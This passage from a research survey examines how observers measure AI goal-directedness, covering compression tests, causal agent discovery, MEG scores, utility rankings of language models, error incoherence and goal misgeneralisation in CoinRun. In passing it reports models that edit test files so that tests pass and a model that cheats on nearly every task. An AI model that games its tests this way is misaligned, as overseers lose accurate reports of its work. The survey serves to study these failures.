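| Ran in circles for 25 moves | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 moves, when 36 would have done | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned towards another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Made 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Recording 100 random moves one by one takes 200 bits, and neither the device description nor the agent description was shorter. For the triangle that changed direction, an agent description with one fixed goal took 132.9 bits, more than the device description. The figure of 43.7 bits comes from a version that lets the goal change occasionally and adds a few bits for each change.

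Whether a system is well described as an agent depends partly on the observer, hence Orseau and colleagues' subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency". A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The device description of AlphaGo's network is a huge list of weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. But the short description predicts moves only for an observer who can work out good moves, and the method doesn't count the computation this takes. If device descriptions are penalised for computing time and agent descriptions aren't, almost everything may look like an agent. If neither is penalised, a device description can include a goal-seeking program, which adds only a fixed amount to its length.

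### Changing what an action does

In another kind of test, the observer intervenes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would have changed its policy if its actions had affected the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, so a method that looks only at what a system actually does may count it as an agent, even though the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

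They also point out that compression can't help when a system has very few possible behaviours, since the plain list is already short. Their own example is a mouse with a single choice. It stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Its chances of getting the cheese are

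$$\text{right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70, \qquad \text{left: } 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$$

so it should go right. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the figures swap and it should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that changes its choice in both cases is responding to the consequences of its moves. One that keeps going right was only in the habit of it.

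A mouse can adapt to a change in the cheese's location only if it can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish moving the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, from changing the odds of finding it in each place over many trials, so that the mouse can learn. They use the second kind of experiment to draw a diagram of which parts of a situation respond to which others. Under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can then work out from the diagram which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve, without anyone specifying the agent in advance.

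Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen once training ends and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. On this view, much of the goal-directedness of simple agents belongs to the process that made them. For such systems, applying the agent description to the training process gives a good prediction of how behaviour will change.

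Language models are harder to classify because they can adapt to information in the prompt without their weights changing. Someone could apply the test to the model that edited test files by telling it, truthfully, that a separate program will restore the original files before anyone runs them, so editing them would no longer make the tests pass. A model that stopped editing would fit the description "it wants the tests to pass" much better than one that edited as often as before. Zhong and colleagues did something similar by changing GPT-5's instructions, but they changed what the user asked for, not what the edit would achieve.

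### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies a system as either an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a quantity, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

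The supposition has to allow for incompetence, or else only perfect players would count as having goals. So for each level of average success that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. Call the set of these policies $\Pi_U$. The score for a system with policy $\pi$ is

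$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm increases with the probability that the policy $\pi'$ gives to what the system did, and the second is the score of a blind guess, which is subtracted. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the system's behaviour, and the maximum selects the level of competence that best predicts that behaviour.

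In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The most random policy for any level of success goes towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives exactly 0.8. The score, in natural logarithms, is

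$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure treats reliable avoidance as equally good evidence of a goal. The robot in the maze would score about 27 bits over its 20 moves if the utility function gave it a point for each best move. That is how many fewer bits it takes to describe its moves using the goal than by assuming random movement, not counting the bits needed to name the goal.

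Multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since the units are arbitrary. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching a class of utility functions for the one that scores highest.

In one test of both versions, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while wind blew it towards a cliff. The scores fell as the agent's moves became more random. They also fell when the goal area grew while the agent played perfectly, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The search over unknown goals still gave a high score, however, because the agent headed for the nearest part of the goal area, as an agent that wanted only those squares would. Since more than one goal can fit the same behaviour, the best-scoring goal was narrower than the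 one the agent was actually optimising.

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it writes is uninformative. They would score outcomes in the world instead, but then an observer who doesn't think of the right outcome may get a misleadingly low score. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single early choice leads them into different surroundings, and that computing the score may be impractical in complicated environments.

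### Cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They discuss cases that pose problems for MacDermott and colleagues' definition.

If the maze contains no cheese, nobody can tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about, and the formula gives both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly reply that no behaviour could score above zero in that maze, so the score doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. But MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system isn't goal-directed.

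In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random movement and a search for the black hole therefore look the same. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how the observer formalises the situation. This seems less damaging than they suggest. If every move leads to the same utility, only one level of success is possible, and the most random policy that reaches it is to choose moves at random, so every mouse scores zero.

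Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any cheese. It may want to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. It may want to eat now, or just to have the cheese. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Similarly, a model that "wants the tests to pass" may want these tests to pass, or want the user to believe that they pass, or want to finish the task.

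Adding a second mouse causes a different problem, because if both want the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such situations, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that ignoring this mutual influence to make the calculation manageable leaves out what matters in practice, because AI systems interact with people and with each other.

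They recommend watching systems in realistic simulations without trying to define the systems' goals. But they are open to the view that the measures are useful heuristics for researchers who make their assumptions explicit, and that may be all Dennett's mild realism requires. The objections do count against anyone who thinks a high score shows they have found a system's one true goal, or who compares scores that rest on different choices of variables.

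### Whether models use the abilities they have

A low score can also mean that a system is trying hard and isn't very good. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who helped develop both causal measures, wanted to separate effort from ability in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare how well a model does on a task with how well it would do if it used all the relevant abilities it has:

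$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average result. Suppose choosing at random gives towers of 15 cm on average, a model using its full abilities would reach 16.8 cm, and it reaches 16.2 cm. Then its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it uses its full abilities.

The researchers calculated $R_{\text{full}}$ by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had three to five blocks of different heights and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the height. The researchers first asked each model only to measure a block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.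 In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program disrupted one in five of their actions and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Repeating measurements makes comparisons much more reliable. If one block is 8 cm high and another 9 cm, a single measurement of each will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With nine measurements of each, the error rate falls below 1%.

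Most of the eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, didn't use their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, then moved on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o built requested arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models on the task that combined planning and building. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

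The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that this sort of effort is a fairly stable trait. An observer could use it to predict which models will cut corners. But the simplest agent model, which assumes that the system wants the tallest tower and can measure accurately, makes the wrong prediction. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have given models competing goals, such as keeping their answers short. Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so they can't use it to test this.

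Some models may also have failed to see how the parts of the task fitted together, although the researchers found that they nearly always had the right idea. The experiments date from the spring of 2025, and all the tasks involved blocks. They leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. So the results don't show how much effort present-day coding agents put into a task.

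### One ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have coherent preferences of their own, rather than giving them a goal as Everitt and colleagues did. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

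To turn the answers into a ranking, they assumed that each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and that its utility varies randomly around that average with a spread of $\sigma$. The probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If $x$ is one unit better than $y$ and both spreads are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

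Larger models gave more coherent answers. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices between pairs more accurately than smaller models'. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, as decision theory requires of a rational agent.

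A single ranking of 500 outcomes predicts most of the answers across the 124,750 possible pairs, so it describes the answers more briefly than a full list would. But a ranking isn't necessarily a goal. If a model always chose the more cheerfully worded option, its choices would contain no cycles either.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to close this gap with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60% of cases. That is probably far better than chance when there are many options, but the ranking still mispredicted up to four choices in ten, and the test covered only stated choices, not actions.

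The best-known result concerns trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny such a preference if asked directly. They fitted the utility of $N$ lives in a country as $a \ln N + b$. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

A model whose answers hardly depend on the number of lives has a small $a$, so even a slight preference between countries produces an enormous exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure is calculated from many small choices, and it would be risky to predict from it that GPT-4o would act that way.

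### Disputes about the ranking

Later researchers have disputed whether these preferences are stable. *Utility Engineering* did not let models answer that they had no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers with and without a neutral option, and found that forcing a choice produced a ranking of countries. It concludes that such answers result largely from how researchers ask. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several earlier studies, including some in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on the method of asking, and others in which models' stated values differed substantially from their choices.

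The setting matters as well as the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model doesn't have a single set of preferences, because the deployment context reshapes them. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, averaged over different framings and treated the remaining variation as noise.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that treatment directly. Under a model like Mazeika and colleagues', a system will choose $x$ over $y$ more than half the time only if $x$ has the higher average utility. Its usual choices can therefore never form a cycle, whatever the noise. But suppose that a system has three different rankings of the outcomes A, B and C, and uses each a third of the time:

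- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three, no single ranking can produce that pattern, even with random noise. The paper found that the inconsistencies in models' choices had structure that random noise around one ranking doesn't explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. The alternative, stated in its title, is that several rankings predict the choices better than one.

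This is consistent with the low rate of cycles in the largest models, because a single ranking can predict most choices correctly while its errors still follow a pattern. Similarly, in Dennett's example of two gamblers, Brown found a pattern in what Jones treated as noise.

Results on newer models are also mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four subject areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and subject was 88.9%. A single ranking therefore still predicts answers to more questions of the same kind very well. But the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour.

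*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies models that estimate what options are worth to a person from that person's description of their preferences. It tests whether one stable utility in dollars could reproduce a model's average numerical judgments, and reports that none could. This is weaker evidence about a model's own goals, since the model is judging for someone else. The finding matters more to people who want to use a model as a stand-in for a customer.

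### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Preferences between imaginary outcomes may be a poor guide to how a model fails at real work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the errors themselves. If a model pursues the wrong goal, it should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. If it is a "hot mess", it will go wrong differently each time. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

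$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around the average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its answers vary but are right on average.

The tests covered difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Errors were more incoherent on problems where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such problems are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The long attempts were about as accurate but still more incoherent. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected,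 it gave a different answer almost every time.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As they made the transformers bigger, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

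Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure of incoherence can't fully support this, because it treats anything a model does only sometimes as variance. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability $q$, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The error is $1-q$, the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is $q$. A model that fails one run in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, whether those failures were random mistakes or the result of the same deliberate plan. An agent that cheats only when it sees a good opportunity would therefore look incoherent.

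The tasks also had well-defined right answers. Hägele and colleagues say they saw no meaningful mismatch in these tasks between what training rewarded and what people wanted, and that consistent error might come to dominate where there is such a mismatch. Reward hacking involves this kind of mismatch, and the Qwen model in *Countdown-Code*, for example, cheated almost every time. So the "hot mess" result is better evidence about models that fail at a task than about models that have learned to cheat at it.

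When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. Averaging is much less useful for actions, since an agent that has deleted a file can't undo the deletion by averaging over other attempts.

### How well one set of goals fits

A single fixed set of goals summarises well how current models answer questions about their preferences. It predicts about 94% of new answers when the new questions resemble the old ones. It does worse on open-ended questions, and researchers keep finding that the ranking of preferences changes with the context and how the questions are asked. The evidence on long tasks is thinner, but it suggests that many models pursue their assigned goals with less than their full ability, and that their mistakes become less predictable as the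 work goes on. A ranking taken from a questionnaire may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar settings.

Agent-level prediction can still work in such cases. No single goal fit Orseau and colleagues' triangle well, but a goal that changed once fit it very well. A language model may similarly need an agent model whose goals depend on the instructions and the setting. If the observer has to add only a few such conditions, the description is still much shorter than a list of the language model's behaviour. If every new context needs its own entry, the agent model becomes like the patched rule for the robot, which always fits the moves already seen and predicts nothing about the next swap.

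The studies of language models mostly compare one agent description with another or with chance. They don't run the comparison that Orseau and colleagues proposed, between the best agent description and the best description without goals. A rule such as "choose the option described more favourably in the training text" could plausibly account for the preference data. If it predicted the answers as well as the fitted utilities do, a new set of questions wouldn't distinguish the two. As with the lamp, someone would have to change the consequences of the model's choices and see whether the choices changed too.

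## Why behaviour alone does not settle which goals a system has

If researchers could run every such experiment on a model, changing the consequences of its choices in every possible way, they would know its whole policy. Many different sets of goals would still fit that policy. In practice, researchers have even less evidence, because they see the model in only some situations, and those may not include the ones that worry them.

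### A utility function for anything

People who describe powerful AI systems by their goals often appeal to consistency. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one she prefers. A trader can swap her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving her with an apple again and three pennies poorer. Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to show, roughly, that an agent that cannot be exploited in this way acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people conclude that a very capable system would pursue a goal relentlessly, since it would presumably notice and repair its own inconsistencies.

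Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, objects that every system already maximises some utility function, whether or not it has goals. Let $\pi(h)$ be the action that a system takes after $h$, the full history of what has happened so far, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a utility function gives a system one point for each step on which it follows its own policy. Over 100 steps, the system scores 100, and anything that departs from that policy even once scores at most 99. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. The woman who swaps fruit is also a perfect maximiser if her utility function covers whole histories and gives the highest value to the one with the swaps she made.

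Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a system maximises one rules nothing out. It also doesn't help predict what the system will do, because nobody can write down the function without already knowing the system's behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, compares this to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

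A robot that just twitches differs from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. The second would have a reason to guard its power supply and stock up on spare parts, because a broken robot can't twitch. But the two may behave in exactly the same way until something threatens them. Saying that a robot has a goal tells us something about it only if we limit which utility functions count as goals.

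One way to exclude the function above is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, but that also excludes things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. Training gives a good reason to expect goals. When developers grade a system on results, it scores lower if it goes round in circles, so training on long tasks should favour systems that steer towards outcomes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence itself also pushes systems in that direction. Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he points out that this is a prediction about what people will do, which the theorems don't prove.

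Fernandez suggests a third limit, which resembles the formal tests in the previous section. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and works out which twitches would maximise $U$. So he would call a system goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it.

Shah replied that this proves too much if it is meant to show that a system is dangerous. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop treats it as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another participant in the discussion argued that to find out whether an agent model best predicts a system someone plans to build, we would have to work out what the system will do, and by then we could check directly whether it will deceive us.

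### Wants and mistakes

These limits rule out silly goals, but a harder problem remains because agents make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start with an observer who knows a person's entire policy and so can already predict everything the person will do. The observer wants to know what the person wants. That means splitting the policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour, with all the person's skill and biases included:

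$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose that Sam always eats salad at noon and crisps at midnight. The table gives four ways to split this policy.

| What Sam finds rewarding | How Sam plans | The story |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy food | Picks the best option at noon and the worst at midnight | He wants to be healthy but is weak-willed at night |
| Salad at noon, crisps at midnight | Always picks the best option | He does exactly what he wants |
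| Nothing | Picks salad at noon and crisps at midnight, whatever the reward | He acts out of habit and has no goals |
| Unhealthy food | Picks the worst option at noon and the best at midnight | He wants to ruin his health and fails every lunchtime |

All four predict the same meals. The same constructions work for any policy. For the second, give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which is the trivial utility function again. The third uses a planner that ignores the reward. For the fourth, take any split that fits, reverse the reward, and define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. The two reversals cancel:

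$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So the observer can attribute any reward function at all to Sam, provided that the planner makes up the difference.

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't completely determine a reward function. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choices, but this is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. Two reward functions can also recommend the same actions in one setting and different actions in another, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a rational agent in more settings. More observation doesn't help with Sam, because the observer in this example has already seen everything he would do.

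Choosing the simplest split does little to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a split's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a split's planner to its reward gives the policy, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. The strange splits are hardly more complex than that. If the shortest program for Sam's policy is a million bits long, for example, the split in which he wants nothing takes those million bits plus a short instruction to ignore the reward.

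They argue that the sensible split takes longer to describe, because it has to specify how and when Sam falls short. In one experiment, for example, looking at the last digits of their own social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of each effect. It also has to settle questions that behaviour leaves open, since people from different cultures explain the same action differently and people sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational.

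The reversed split is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it adds just two reversals. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Sam values his health or wants to destroy it.

This argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible split has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a planner take little code. They only conjecture that the sensible split takes more code than some alternatives, but their result about reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture. They also find that simplicity still fails to identify the sensible split when a program's running time is counted along with its length.

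### What people assume about each other

People infer each other's goals all the time, though, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. Most of us would choose the first story about Sam because we assume that people usually want to be healthy and that willpower is weaker at night. If Sam tells us in the morning that he regrets the crisps, that counts as evidence only if we also assume that regret shows what he wants.

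Dennett's rules about what a system ought to believe and want are normative assumptions, and the formal tests rely on similar ones. In the maze example, the agent description was that the robot usually takes the best move towards the lamp. The description that the robot wants to avoid the lamp and usually takes the worst move for doing so would have fitted its behaviour equally well, and would have been nearly the same length in bits.

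Machine learning researchers often assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This excludes the story in which Sam wants to be ill. But Sam eats crisps every midnight, so his mistakes aren't random, and a program that assumes noisy rationality would infer that he wants crisps at midnight. Assumptions about specific biases would help, and some researchers infer a person's biases and preferences together.

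Normative assumptions work well when people interpret each other, because people are alike, but nobody knows which ones suit a neural network. Training provides some evidence, since rewarding a network for succeeding at a task is unlikely to produce one that tries to fail and consistently succeeds by mistake. More ordinary ambiguities remain, such as why the coding model edits the test.

Sometimes we can separate two explanations of an action by looking at how the agent made its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could explain why. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is very unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a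 big pot and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand.

If Alice runs on a program, we can read it. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Reading the program tells us which goal Alice has only if the variable called "chance of winning" tracks her chance of winning. Its name doesn't guarantee that, and the variables in a neural network don't have names.

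### Flies and black dots

Fodor used frogs to raise a similar problem about evolution. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small black dots. Where frogs live, these dots are nearly always flies, so a frog that aims at dots catches about as many flies as one that aims at flies, and natural selection favours both in the same way. *Against Darwinism* points out that a mechanism selected for catching flies is not thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if the two always coincide. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection, because there ought to be a fact about which one the frog is after.

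Suppose we flick a black bead past the frog and it snaps. It may have wanted black dots all along, or it may have wanted a fly and mistaken the bead for one. As with Sam, either a different goal or a mistake could explain the behaviour. Either way, we now know that the frog will snap at beads, which we couldn't have learned by watching it eat flies.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a machine version of this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning on many different levels, rewarding it only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

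Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Anyone watching it in training would have correctly predicted that it would reach the coin, and "it wants the coin" would have seemed an excellent agent model, but "it wants to go right" fitted the same evidence equally well. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of ability, such as getting stuck.

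Counting the coins an agent collects can hide which goal it learned. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin is often on the way. The 3.63-point difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it need not mean that the agent partly learned to get the coin. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept going right after passing it.

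The agent might still have wanted to reach the wall at the end, rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

They also found that two parts of the agent had learned different things. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect, to guide the actor's learning. The developers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the actor had learned to move right. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. There is no obvious reason to call the coin, the wall or moving right the agent's real goal, but only the actor's tendency to move right predicted what the agent would do.

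In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The rewards had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

A third agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys shown on screen as already collected.

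Small changes to the training levels reduced the CoinRun problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent got much better at pursuing it in new places, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

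The agent could instead have learned some odd rule that fitted the few varied levels and failed elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin, which suggests that this was the easier rule to learn once going right no longer always worked. In the maze, by contrast, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere, and widening the area where the cheese could appear in training helped only gradually. Whether a little variation is enough seems to depend on the task.

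Langosco and colleagues could say beforehand that this kind of failure requires a substitute goal that correlates with the reward during training but not later, and that this goal should be easier to learn than the intended one. This prediction is based on training and doesn't identify the substitute goal. They found out that the agent would run through a wall only by building one and testing the agent.

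### Why old successes may not carry over

Shah raised a related objection to basing arguments about AI risk on Dennett's intentional stance. Those arguments predict that a system will do something new after deployment, such as cause human extinction. If calling the system an agent only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, the evidence for that comes from situations people have already observed, none of which involved human extinction. So we need another reason to expect the intentional stance to keep working in the new situation. Shah suggests that this reason could come from the details of how the system works, trends that researchers can extrapolate, or the system's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution its training tends to favour when several fit the data.

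In the same discussion, a reply that Shah agreed with was that we can require an agent model to predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones. We would want such a model to mirror whatever causes the behaviour, and that takes assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases. These assumptions explain when the agent model will carry over to new situations, but they don't replace the idea of an agent, which remains useful because the failures people worry about would look to us like the pursuit of a goal.

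An account of a system's goals should hold in new situations, but this requirement doesn't tell us in advance which account will. For an agent trained in a game where the coin was always at the right, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" would both have looked acceptable until someone moved the coin. Anyone who knew from the training data that the coin had always been there would have known to move it, and would have had less confidence in either account before that test.

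Shah's objection also applies to lower-level descriptions. One explanation blamed KataGo's blind spot on its convolutional architecture, but it failed when researchers found the same weakness in a transformer. We need a reason to expect any theory based on past cases to apply to new ones. When we model people as agents, their similarity to each other is a good reason. For a trained network, we have to find the reason, and we would expect to find it in facts about the network's training or circuits.

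### Do AI systems have a goal inside them?

The reply to Shah leaves open what a goal is. *Goal realists* hold that goals are inner states that explain behaviour, while *goal reductionists* hold that talk of goals only classifies it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) defends reductionism as part of a case against the claim that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly work against their developers. On this view, a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts trigger, and people may find it convenient to describe the network as having a goal.

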